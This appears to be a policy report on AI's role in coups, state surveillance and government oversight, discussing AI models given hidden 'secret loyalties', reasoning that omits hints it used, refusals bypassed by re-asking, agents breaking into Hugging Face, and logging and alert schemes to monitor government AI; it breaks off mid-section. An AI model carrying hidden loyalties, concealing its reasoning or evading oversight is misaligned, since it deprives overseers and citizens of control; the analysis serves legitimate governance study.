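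Making AI reliably obedient doesn't solve this. Forethought points out that even a perfectly aligned model would be catastrophic if it obeyed someone staging a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines that extreme case. It notes that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, and describes three ways AI could free a small group from this need. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its models a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person, and the army would acquire that loyalty along with the models. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

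The June 2026 executive order gives parts of the US government early access to new models, which worries Forethought. A month's lead is useful to a hacker, but it is much smaller than the overwhelming advantage that Davidson and his co-authors have in mind.

### What commanders did in Seoul

Forethought's example of human refusal is South Korea's crisis of December 2024. It says various commanders refused orders and probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The record mostly supports this, though many of them stalled rather than openly refused.

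President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm on 3 December. The National Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote of its members. A military decree banned political activity, including the assembly's, and soldiers and police went to the assembly building. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, sent troops who broke windows to get in. He later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and that he had not carried out the order.

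Officers below him slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who worked at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul, withheld clearance for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Army headquarters approved the flight about 40 minutes later. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his superior had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading there. A battalion commander, Kim Hyung-ki, said he hadn't passed a similar order on to his men.

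Meanwhile, lawmakers climbed the fence and their staff barricaded the corridors. At about 1 am, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that the assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

Some of these officers had reason to exaggerate their reluctance, because they faced or could have faced charges. But the delay to the helicopters is hard to dismiss. It probably mattered, because many lawmakers were still on their way when the soldiers were due to land. Software that checked only whether the flight came from an authorised unit would have cleared it in seconds.

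But human refusal often fails. In May 1980, South Korean paratroopers enforcing an earlier period of martial law killed well over 100 people in the city of Gwangju. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese army jailed him and sent the troops without him. Officers' discretion also makes military coups possible. An elected government with an army of lawful, obedient machines might lose the safeguard of human refusal, but it would also have less to fear from its generals.

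Armies are not close to running without soldiers. Even in Ukraine, drones that need little or no human help have yet to fulfill their promise, according to a former Ukrainian adviser cited in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. AI is further along in taking over staff work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the Pentagon used AI a good deal to plan strikes in its war with Iran. He explained that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. AI may therefore replace the planners who could question a strike well before it replaces the soldiers who could refuse to carry it out.

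### The falling cost of surveillance

The cost of labour has long protected people from the state. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following someone secretly with a team of cars cost $275 an hour. A GPS tracker cost about $10 an hour if police used it for a day, and 36 cents an hour if they used it for four weeks.

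Trackers made it cheap to collect information, but people still had to interpret it. Suppose a government holds the messages of a million people who each send 50 a day. A clerk who spends five seconds on each message could read 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so the government would need almost 8,700 clerks every day. If an average message is 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which AI suppliers charge) and a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, the government could use the model to read every message for $150 a day. A model 50 times as expensive would cost $7,500 a day, still far less than the clerks' wages.

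The model would make mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of the messages, investigators would have 500,000 false leads a day. That is a serious problem for a government that has to prove its cases in court, but much less so for one that only wants to frighten people. Forethought expects cheap data processing to make it possible to prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale. Any of the 8,700 clerks might also have leaked the programme to a journalist, so automating their work makes surveillance easier to hide as well as cheaper.

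### A state that is too strong or too weak

Keeping AI away from governments would have its own dangers. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier describe them in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). They use a framework from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and restrain each other. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan". A state that becomes too weak to enforce laws or settle disputes is an "absent Leviathan", which leaves people at the mercy of whoever has power locally.

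Bullock, Hammond and Krier think advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everybody. But if companies, criminals and other private groups adopt it faster than the state does, they could outmatch its police, regulators and courts, and citizens might no longer see a reason to obey a government that can't protect them.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier also describe how automation shifts discretion within agencies. A caseworker who decides each claim has some discretion, and can notice when a rule produces an absurd result. In an automated agency, the people who design the system make most of those choices in advance. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which replaced officials' inquiries with automatic letters. Bullock and his colleagues want agencies to combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and they want regulation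 to adapt as the technology changes.

Their account is more useful as a warning than as a guide to particular decisions, because it doesn't measure how far a given system would move a country in either direction. A country may also move both ways at once, for example if its government becomes very good at finding protesters but stays useless at catching online fraudsters. But the framework explains why a general ban on AI in government would be a poor answer to the risk of coups.

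### Could AI make government easier to inspect?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could strengthen oversight. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public can't easily follow what experts do. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Since 1887, American law has responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons, but these procedures have accumulated until they are hard to follow too. To change one number in its standard for fine-particle air pollution, the government took three years, processed 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

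AI could make such records much less work to read. At present, a judge's staff may only be able to confirm that the agency followed the right steps. With AI, they could ask a model which comments challenged the agency's main assumption and whether the agency had answered them. Caputo calls this *scrutability*, meaning that overseers can understand both why the government made a decision and who was responsible for it.

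Caputo proposes three legal changes to go with the technology. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and so require a new legal process. If a benefits agency's updated fraud model flagged twice as many single parents, the agency would have to go through that process rather than treat the change as a software update. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI, instead of deferring to their expertise.

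This could work, but only if the overseers have the complete record and a model that the agency doesn't control. An agency that writes the record, supplies the software that summarises it and chooses the auditor would in effect be reviewing itself. Caputo's proposal to reward audits also requires courts that can recognise a bad audit. Otherwise agencies will complete audits as a formality, as they do security checklists.

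The model's explanation must also match its actual reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hints to the answers to test questions and examined their written reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the result gives reason to doubt Forethought's claim that AI is in principle much easier to audit than people because it thinks out loud. Records of a system's actions are better evidence than its explanations for them.

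Administrative law is also weakest where officials' refusal matters most. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main American statute on how agencies make decisions, exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its rule-making procedures. Caputo's proposals suit a pollution standard or a benefits claim much better than a secret search or an order to deploy troops.

### Five ways to rebuild the check

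Forethought wants agencies to log all their AI use and treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy without the National Archives' permission. A useful log would include every instruction, answer and action, along with the model version and the user's name. The main weakness is that the agency would normally hold the log, and an official who breaks the law has a reason to edit it.

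An agency can make later changes to its logs detectable by depositing a short digital fingerprint of each day's log with a court. The fingerprint reveals none of the log's secrets, but changing even one word of the log would produce a different fingerprint, so a judge would know that someone had altered it. This method can't expose an action that the agency never logged, and the National Archives already lets agencies skip the usual retention rules for some AI use.

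Nobody could read all those logs, so Forethought proposes software that automatically flags suspicious activity to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews some secret surveillance. The outside body should choose what triggers an alert, because an agency that sets the threshold can set it too high for any alert to be sent.

Even then, false alarms could overwhelm the judges. Suppose an agency's AI takes a million actions a day, ten of them unlawful, and the software catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one lawful action in a thousand. The judges would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of them genuine. Alerts would work better for a short list of rare and serious events, such as a search for a legislator's location or an attempt to turn off the log.

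A system could require several officials to enter separate keys before it does something dangerous. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons, along with limits on how much force one person can command and on where the weapons can operate. The rule protects the public only if at least one keyholder can refuse without losing their job. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs to confirm that a launch order is genuine, but the president alone decides whether to launch.

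The Seoul helicopters illustrate both the benefit and the flaw. The flight needed another command's approval, which gave Colonel Kim a chance to hold it back, but army headquarters could overrule him.

*Stronger audits.* Forethought would give GAO more capacity to examine AI in national security. More staff would help, but GAO's review of DOGE showed that agencies may withhold records. GAO can sue for records in some cases, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress would have to change that law before GAO could insist on seeing how the NSA uses a model. Audits are also too slow to stop a coup, though they can establish what happened and deter officials who expect to be in office when the findings appear.

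*Protected whistleblowing.* An employee who sees a secret abuse can be the only source of evidence about it. Forethought wants national security workers to be able to talk to Congress more freely. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee takes an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who sends it to the agency's head to pass on to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had judged it urgent and credible.

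A direct route to a committee would fix that fault, but there would still be few witnesses if five operators and a model replaced 200 analysts, particularly if the agency picked the five for their loyalty. Protection should therefore also cover the suppliers' engineers, who may be the only other people who know how the system works.

Whoever runs these checks must be independent of the president, which has become harder to arrange in the United States. As Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress can no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Trump had already dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A president could also dismiss the head of a new watchdog inside the executive branch, so it would be safer to put one in the courts or Congress.

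### Law-following AI

The most ambitious proposal is to build AI systems that can refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the threat of prison or a lawsuit discourages officials from obeying such orders but does not deter software. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that does whatever its user wants, including committing crimes.

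*Law-following AI* is AI designed to refuse instructions that would break the law, whoever gives them, and otherwise to stay loyal to its user. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and would start with the core of constitutional and criminal law. They think the case for requiring AI to follow the law is especially strong in government. Older proposals involved translating statutes into computer code, which works badly for words like "reasonable", but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read the law in ordinary language and reason about it as a lawyer would.

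Suppose a law-following agent had been helping South Korea's army on 3 December 2024. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a national emergency, and the agent might not have known whether President Yoon's reasons were good enough. But the constitution also requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, and the special powers it grants him cover the executive and the courts, not the legislature. An order to drag lawmakers out before they could vote was therefore plainly unlawful, and the agent should have refused it.

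Many cases are less clear. A law-following model working for the Budapest police in 2025 would have had to weigh a Hungarian statute banning Pride marches against an argument that part of the legislation behind the ban violated EU law. The EU's highest court accepted that argument only a year later. In 2002 the US Justice Department told interrogators that some brutal methods were not torture, and withdrew the advice two years later. If a model accepts whatever the government's lawyers conclude, it offers no protection when they are wrong or dishonest. If the supplier trains the model to follow the supplier's own reading of the law, the supplier gets the power over policy that the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. A judge would be the best person to decide, but few operations can wait for a hearing.

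Forethought treats this as an open question, along with which laws the models should follow and where the requirement should apply. A sensible compromise would be for a model to refuse only clear violations. In doubtful cases, it would ask a named official to take responsibility in writing and send a copy to an outside body. This would allow some unlawful orders through, but it would prevent officials from blaming the software later.

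A dishonest user could still get around the model by lying to it, for example by saying that the people in the building were armed attackers. A government with its own copy of the model could retrain it. A model that follows the law will also follow a cruel law that a human official might quietly decline to enforce.

Suppliers may also hesitate to offer the Pentagon models trained to refuse unlawful orders. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Claude's built-in restrictions, a company would want a statute requiring that training.

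None of these safeguards would have been enough alone in Seoul, even if they had all worked as intended.

| Safeguard | What it could have done on 3 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Complete logs** | Nothing that night, but prosecutors would have had less need of officers' memories |
| **Automatic alerts** | Warned the assembly's speaker when the helicopters requested clearance |
| **Approval by several people** | Kept the helicopters on the ground, if army headquarters couldn't overrule the other command |
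| **Stronger audits** | Nothing that night |
| **Protected whistleblowing** | Exposed the plan earlier, if an officer who knew about it had come forward |
| **Law-following AI** | Refused to help remove lawmakers, though perhaps not to help deploy the troops |

### What legislatures have adopted

The European Union has put two of these ideas into law, with large exceptions. Under its AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Two qualified people must also separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. But a country can exempt police and border agencies from the second rule if the rule is disproportionate under its law, and neither rule applies to the military and national security uses that the Act exempts. In July 2025, South Korea's parliament responded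 more directly to its own crisis by barring soldiers and police from entering the assembly during martial law without the speaker's permission.

The US Congress has mostly adopted reporting requirements. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, requires the department to tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that the act also requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track whether their AI is safe, fair and lawful. These requirements are useful, but each agency assesses its own systems.

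The bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version requires that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and stop them, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would track failures and near misses in a central repository. The bill bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose a nuclear target. It largely follows a proposal by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

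Liang notes that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The Pentagon office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House committee's version of the bill covers staff work as well as weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that plans operations or recommends targets, which would include the systems that worry Clark. The bill the House passed in July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

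Neither version appears to require alerts to an outside body, approval from outside the chain of command, or models that refuse unlawful orders. Both mainly help the Pentagon supervise its own people and machines, which is useful against error and loss of control but less so against unlawful orders from the top.

Neither version had become law by early December. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's bill in July to protest the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that staff from the two committees have since been negotiating a compromise. On 28 November, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) described a final version as still under negotiation. If Congress doesn't pass a compromise before 3 January, both bills expire.

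On 3 December, without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon published a schedule for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Losing the bill might only delay its AI provisions by a year, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. He could put his language into the bill for fiscal 2028, and perhaps strengthen it. Adam Smith, his likely counterpart in the House, has said that his party's top priority on the committee will be oversight of the Pentagon and the administration. Greenberg Traurig reports that Smith plans more public testimony by senior officials, a revived investigations subcommittee and a review of contracts with private companies. The reported plans don't mention AI specifically, but the contract review could show what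 the Pentagon's AI suppliers have agreed to.

Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and work with it on their response, when Congress asks about what they do for the government, according to Defense Daily. That could discourage AI companies from telling a committee about a problem that an agency would prefer to hide.

War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued before the election that Congress can't legally force an unwilling executive to follow its statutes and has to rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since courts sometimes enforce statutes when someone with standing sues, but it fairly describes secret military programmes. Funding is the most practical of the three. The Senate's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing about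 a laboratory project. Congress could likewise withhold money for an AI system until the Pentagon lets cleared inspectors read the system's logs.

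## Would denying frontier tools to weakly governed states reduce harm?

Congress can withhold an agency's money until inspectors have read its logs, but many legislatures lack that power. For those countries, a supplier or its home government could withhold the model until the state can show that it controls its agencies. This would be a new policy, because the people now deciding who receives restricted models don't appear to consider how well a government supervises itself. Whether it would reduce harm depends on what the state would have done with the model and what it would use instead.

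### What a government loses by waiting

Regulators find it hard to judge a tool they have never used. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) warned that the US government was drifting into this position. Private-sector job adverts were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. Vaintrob expected the gap to grow, partly because companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next model. The same delay in adoption also leaves an agency further behind when the technology improves faster. An agency without experienced staff struggles to compare products or question its supplier, so AI companies can influence it more easily.

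A state denied frontier models could also adopt them too hastily when the ban ended. Vaintrob argues that an agency that has held off on AI for years may rush to adopt it after a crisis, with little time for testing or security. The models will be more powerful by then, and the agency will have less bargaining power with the companies that make them.

Vaintrob's evidence comes from a rich democracy and dates from early 2025. American agencies have since reported many more uses of AI. One of her figures also weakens the case for unrestricted access, because the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. If other governments spend on AI in the same pattern, their militaries will gain experience with it long before their regulators do.

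In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) focus more on regulators. They want governments to avoid heavy AI rules for now but build the ability to write good ones later, by making developers report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. Hiring and secure testing take years to set up, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late. Testing also trains the testers, who would get no practice on the best models if their country couldn't have them.

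Winter and Bullock write about the United States and the European Union. They think the stakes justify paying for a measure even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. A government that struggles to pay its teachers can't follow that advice, so someone else would have to fund its testers.

### Poverty is not abuse

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the ministry shut down its tax and customs systems. Attacks on other agencies followed, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica is one of the most stable democracies in Latin America, and its poor computer security was not evidence that its police would misuse an AI model.

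A rule that withheld models from states with few specialists would exclude many countries like Costa Rica but allow access to a rich autocracy with an effective secret police, the kind of state most able to abuse a model. Low capacity often reflects poverty or reliance on foreign suppliers who don't share their expertise. Denying such a state the next tool would leave it just as poor and dependent.

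States with weak defences also have the most to gain from help in finding their own flaws. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that, in a test, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Attackers have even longer to exploit the flaws when users install updates late.

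*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that defenders with the best closed models can use the months before open-weight models reach similar abilities to prepare for attackers who will have those abilities without the safeguards. A state that can't use the closed models loses this preparation time but will face the same attackers.

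Denial would also give the supplier's home government a new kind of power over other countries. For most closed frontier models, that is the US government, whose export controls briefly cut off even close allies in June. It could also use a power to withhold models from badly governed states as leverage in a dispute about tariffs or military bases. The other state would have no good way of telling the real reason unless the eligibility tests were public and someone outside the US government applied them.

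### What rulers would gain

A government that needs protection from criminals may also want to find its critics. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This is direct evidence that AI can help rulers stay in power, though it concerns an older technology and a state with a very capable bureaucracy. China also had its own suppliers, so a foreign embargo might have changed little.

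Learning to use AI for surveillance doesn't make a state better at oversight, though supporters of access may hope that a state will become better governed as it learns to use AI. An interior ministry that learns to match phone records with faces acquires databases, analysts and a supplier that knows its needs. An auditor needs a legal right to see records, permission to publish and a job that the minister can't take away. The two can share engineers and computers, but the ministry will usually have more money for both. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, and their expertise didn't help citizens hold the state to account.

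Winter and Bullock accept that governments could use new powers to entrench themselves and punish opponents, so they don't recommend broader emergency powers. They argue that some capacities, such as skill at evaluating models, help a government protect people without making it equally able to threaten them. This suggests deciding access to frontier tools by office and task as well as by country. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise agencies and prevent abuse of the remaining powers, but this is much less reassuring where the ruler controls the legislature.

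Poor security is a reason to limit even an honest government's access, because a thief who copies a model's weights from the government's network puts people in every country at risk. The supplier can avoid this by hosting the model on its own servers.

### Are governments good stewards of AI at all?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2024 that governments in general are poor stewards of AI risk. He reasoned that most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after its leaders had left office, while military advantage and favours to well-organised groups bring benefits sooner. As a precedent, he pointed out that governments raced to build nuclear weapons while restricting civilian nuclear power. He also warned that successful campaigns for regulation can backfire, citing American environmental laws from the 1970s that now delay clean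 energy projects.

Tabarrok was criticizing government control of AI, not discussing exports, but his argument both supports and undermines denying frontier tools to weakly governed states. If governments can't resist dangerous uses of AI, there is good reason to keep the best models away from them. But the government that decides which states to refuse has the same bad incentives.

One reply is that governments don't always act as he predicts. In 2024, for example, the US Commerce Department gave the alignment researcher Paul Christiano a senior post at CAISI's forerunner. Another reply is that regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions, so a government's desire for military AI is no reason to leave companies unregulated. Rules that slowed commercial research might even slow military AI, which draws on that research.

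*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay whose author claims no expertise in government, suggests that state control could leave fewer groups with artificial general intelligence, and so fewer able to misuse it or lose control of it. The essay notes that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography. It also says that government control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and make races between countries more hostile.

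AI models are probably harder to deny to other states than missiles but easier than cryptography. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of scarce chips, which a government can restrict. Once a developer publishes the weights, though, they are as easy to copy as encryption software.

### How far behind are the substitutes?

The latest measurement of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models is from October 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general capabilities, Epoch AI put the average lag between January and May at four months.

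The measured gap depends on the test. In July, AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on separate hacking tasks but almost seven in simulated attacks on whole networks. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

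The lag could also grow. Washington has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers are getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports a forecast that the overall gap could reach nine months. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April.

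A delay of six or seven months matters more for some uses than for others. A government can read its citizens' messages with last year's model, because the messages haven't become any harder to read. But an agency trying to break into a foreign bank's network may face defenders who use this year's model. Denying states frontier tools should therefore do more to prevent attacks on well-defended networks abroad than to prevent surveillance at home.

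Safeguards and prices do little to stop states from using the substitutes. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A long simulated attack cost them about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A state can rent computers to run these models or use a version that someone else hosts.

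Defenders can use substitutes too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks such systems can stop millions more attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. A poorly staffed ministry is closer to the hospital than to Hugging Face in how quickly it can adapt.

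### A worked comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state applies for a frontier model and that its use of the model would cause 15 units of expected harm, mostly through surveillance, and bring 10 units of benefit, mostly by protecting banks and hospitals. If there were no substitute, denial would be the better choice, because the harm prevented would exceed the benefit lost.

Now suppose the state could cause 60% of that harm with open-weight models but get only 20% of the benefit from them. It might read messages well enough with an older model, for example, but struggle to secure its hospitals without the newest one and the supplier's help. Denial then prevents 40% of the harm, or 6 units, and loses 80% of the benefit, or 8 units. The state still does 9 units of harm and gets only 2 units of benefit.

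In general, denial is better when *H*(1 − *h*) is greater than *B*(1 − *b*). Here *H* and *B* are the harm and benefit from access, and *h* and *b* are the shares of each that the state could get elsewhere. Changing one number at a time can reverse the result:

| Change | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 6 | 8 | Access |
| **Only 40% of the harm is possible elsewhere** | 9 | 8 | Denial |
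| **50% of the benefit is available elsewhere** | 6 | 5 | Denial |
| **Expected harm is 25 instead of 15** | 10 | 8 | Denial |

Denial breaks even when about 47% of the harm is possible elsewhere, when 40% of the benefit is available elsewhere, or when the expected harm is 20 units. A model that is much better at hacking than any open-weight rival could bring the harm possible elsewhere below 47% for a state, which would favour denial. Denial would become less useful again as the rivals caught up.

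Nobody appears to have measured these shares for a real state, and a lag in months isn't enough to calculate them. Adding up harms and benefits also assumes that one can offset the other. Safer banks don't compensate a journalist in prison, so a supplier might reasonably refuse access even if the total benefit exceeded the total harm.

### Access in stages

Vaintrob thinks the question of whether governments should adopt AI faster or slower is too crude, and prefers to weigh the pros and cons of particular measures. The same approach works for access to frontier models. In the example, full access adds 6 units of harm and 8 of benefit to what the state can get from open-weight models, a net gain of 2. If limited access added 1 unit of harm and 5 of benefit, the net gain would be 4. But if officials evaded the limits and raised the harm to 4 units, the net gain would fall to 1, and full access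 would have been better.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive uses only** | Helps hospitals and banks quickly | A flaw found at home also exists abroad |
| **Supervised access** | Allows many uses and can catch misuse | The supervisor sees state secrets |
| **Time limits** | The state must keep earning access | They can't recall published or copied weights |
| **Shared regional testing centre** | Spreads the cost of scarce experts | It tests models, not police conduct |
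| **Auditors first** | Overseers learn before the agencies they check | They still need a right to see records |

A state's promise to use a hacking model only for defence gives little assurance, because the same skills can be used for attack. A supplier that hosts the model could instead restrict it to networks that the state has proved it owns, and provide fixes but not working attacks. The supplier could also report flaws in common software to the manufacturer immediately. Otherwise a ministry that found a flaw in its own copy of Windows could use it to attack other Windows computers, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

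Supervised access suits work that isn't purely defensive, such as investigating fraud. An outside inspector would read the logs and could stop the service. Few governments would let a foreign company or the American government do this, and the risk of spying would be a good reason to refuse. A domestic court is a better choice if it is independent, but courts in the states that cause most concern often aren't. In those states, a regional court or a panel that both sides agreed on might be the only acceptable supervisor.

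Time limits on access would make supervision harder to ignore. If access ends after six months unless the inspector approves a renewal, an agency that hides its logs loses the model without anyone having to prove abuse. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event happens. A contract could use one to end access early if the agency searched for a journalist's sources. But the threat of losing access weakens as open-weight models catch up with the supplier's. Hospitals need longer terms than the police, since a sudden cut-off could put them at risk.

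A regional testing centre would address poverty more directly. Ten countries paying $1 million a year each could match CAISI's basic budget. Singapore already runs a centre that trains cybersecurity officials from across South-East Asia. A testing centre would need staff and access to developers' models, and its members would have to trust one another with reports of their weaknesses. It could tell a government whether a model was safe to buy, but a separate body would have to check how the police used it.

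Giving auditors access first is the best answer to the complaint that regulators can't judge tools they have never used. A national audit office, a court or a data protection authority could spend a year using the model on procurement records and practising on logs before any police force received it. The risk is fairly low because auditors usually can't arrest anyone, though a ruler who controls the audit office could use the model to search for irregularities among opposition mayors. Early access would also do little good where agencies can refuse to hand over records, as American agencies did during the audit of DOGE.

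The order in which a state's interior ministry and its independent auditors get a frontier model is much harder to change later, because once the ministry has the model, its minister has little reason to let the auditors catch up. Open-weight models may already have given some ministries a head start, which is a reason to offer capable models to auditors now, even before deciding whether the police should have them.

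## How can a government's capacity and accountability be assessed?

A supplier that offers access in stages has to decide when a government qualifies for the next stage. Several organisations already score countries on how they handle AI. These scores are useful evidence for a company or a foreign ministry, but they are not enough to serve as an entrance test, because they describe whole countries and an agency can be much better or worse than its country's score suggests.

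### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The broadest comparison is the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), published by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. Researchers in 135 countries and territories looked for public evidence of what governments and civil society groups had done about AI between November 2023 and September 2025. The results feed into 38 indicators. Thirty-seven belong to five equally weighted dimensions, one of which is the government's use of AI in public services. The remaining indicator records misuse by the state.

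Each dimension score is a weighted average of three parts. Government policy, which covers both written rules and action to carry them out, counts for 60%, civil society's involvement for 10%, and "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law and access to public information, for 30%. A country that scores 70, 40 and 60 on these parts gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 64.

Suppose the government then closes every group that monitors AI, and the civil society score falls from 40 to 0. The dimension score drops only 4 points, to 60, and the government can regain them by raising its policy score from 70 to about 77. The enabling conditions should eventually get worse too, but they are measured with other organisations' data, which may take a while to reflect the change.

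The average country scored about 35 out of 100 on the index. Where a government had a policy on one of the index's topics, the researchers found evidence in 55% of cases that it had taken steps to implement it. In the Global South, the share was 45%. These figures may be too high, because a single workshop can count as implementation. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, while fewer than 30 had set up an independent oversight body. However, the researchers would have missed any work that governments didn't publicise.

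Governments did especially badly on openness about their own AI systems. While 58% of countries had some policy on AI transparency, only 18% had one that required the government to disclose the systems it uses. Colombia is an exception. In September 2025 its attorney general's office and ombudsman directed public bodies to publish each system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it.

These scores depend heavily on written law. Hungary scored 69 for trust and safety, partly because Adams and colleagues credited EU members with the AI Act and other EU laws on all four of that dimension's policy indicators. Yet nobody enforced the Act against Hungary's facial recognition law, which dates from the same period.

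### How the index handles misuse

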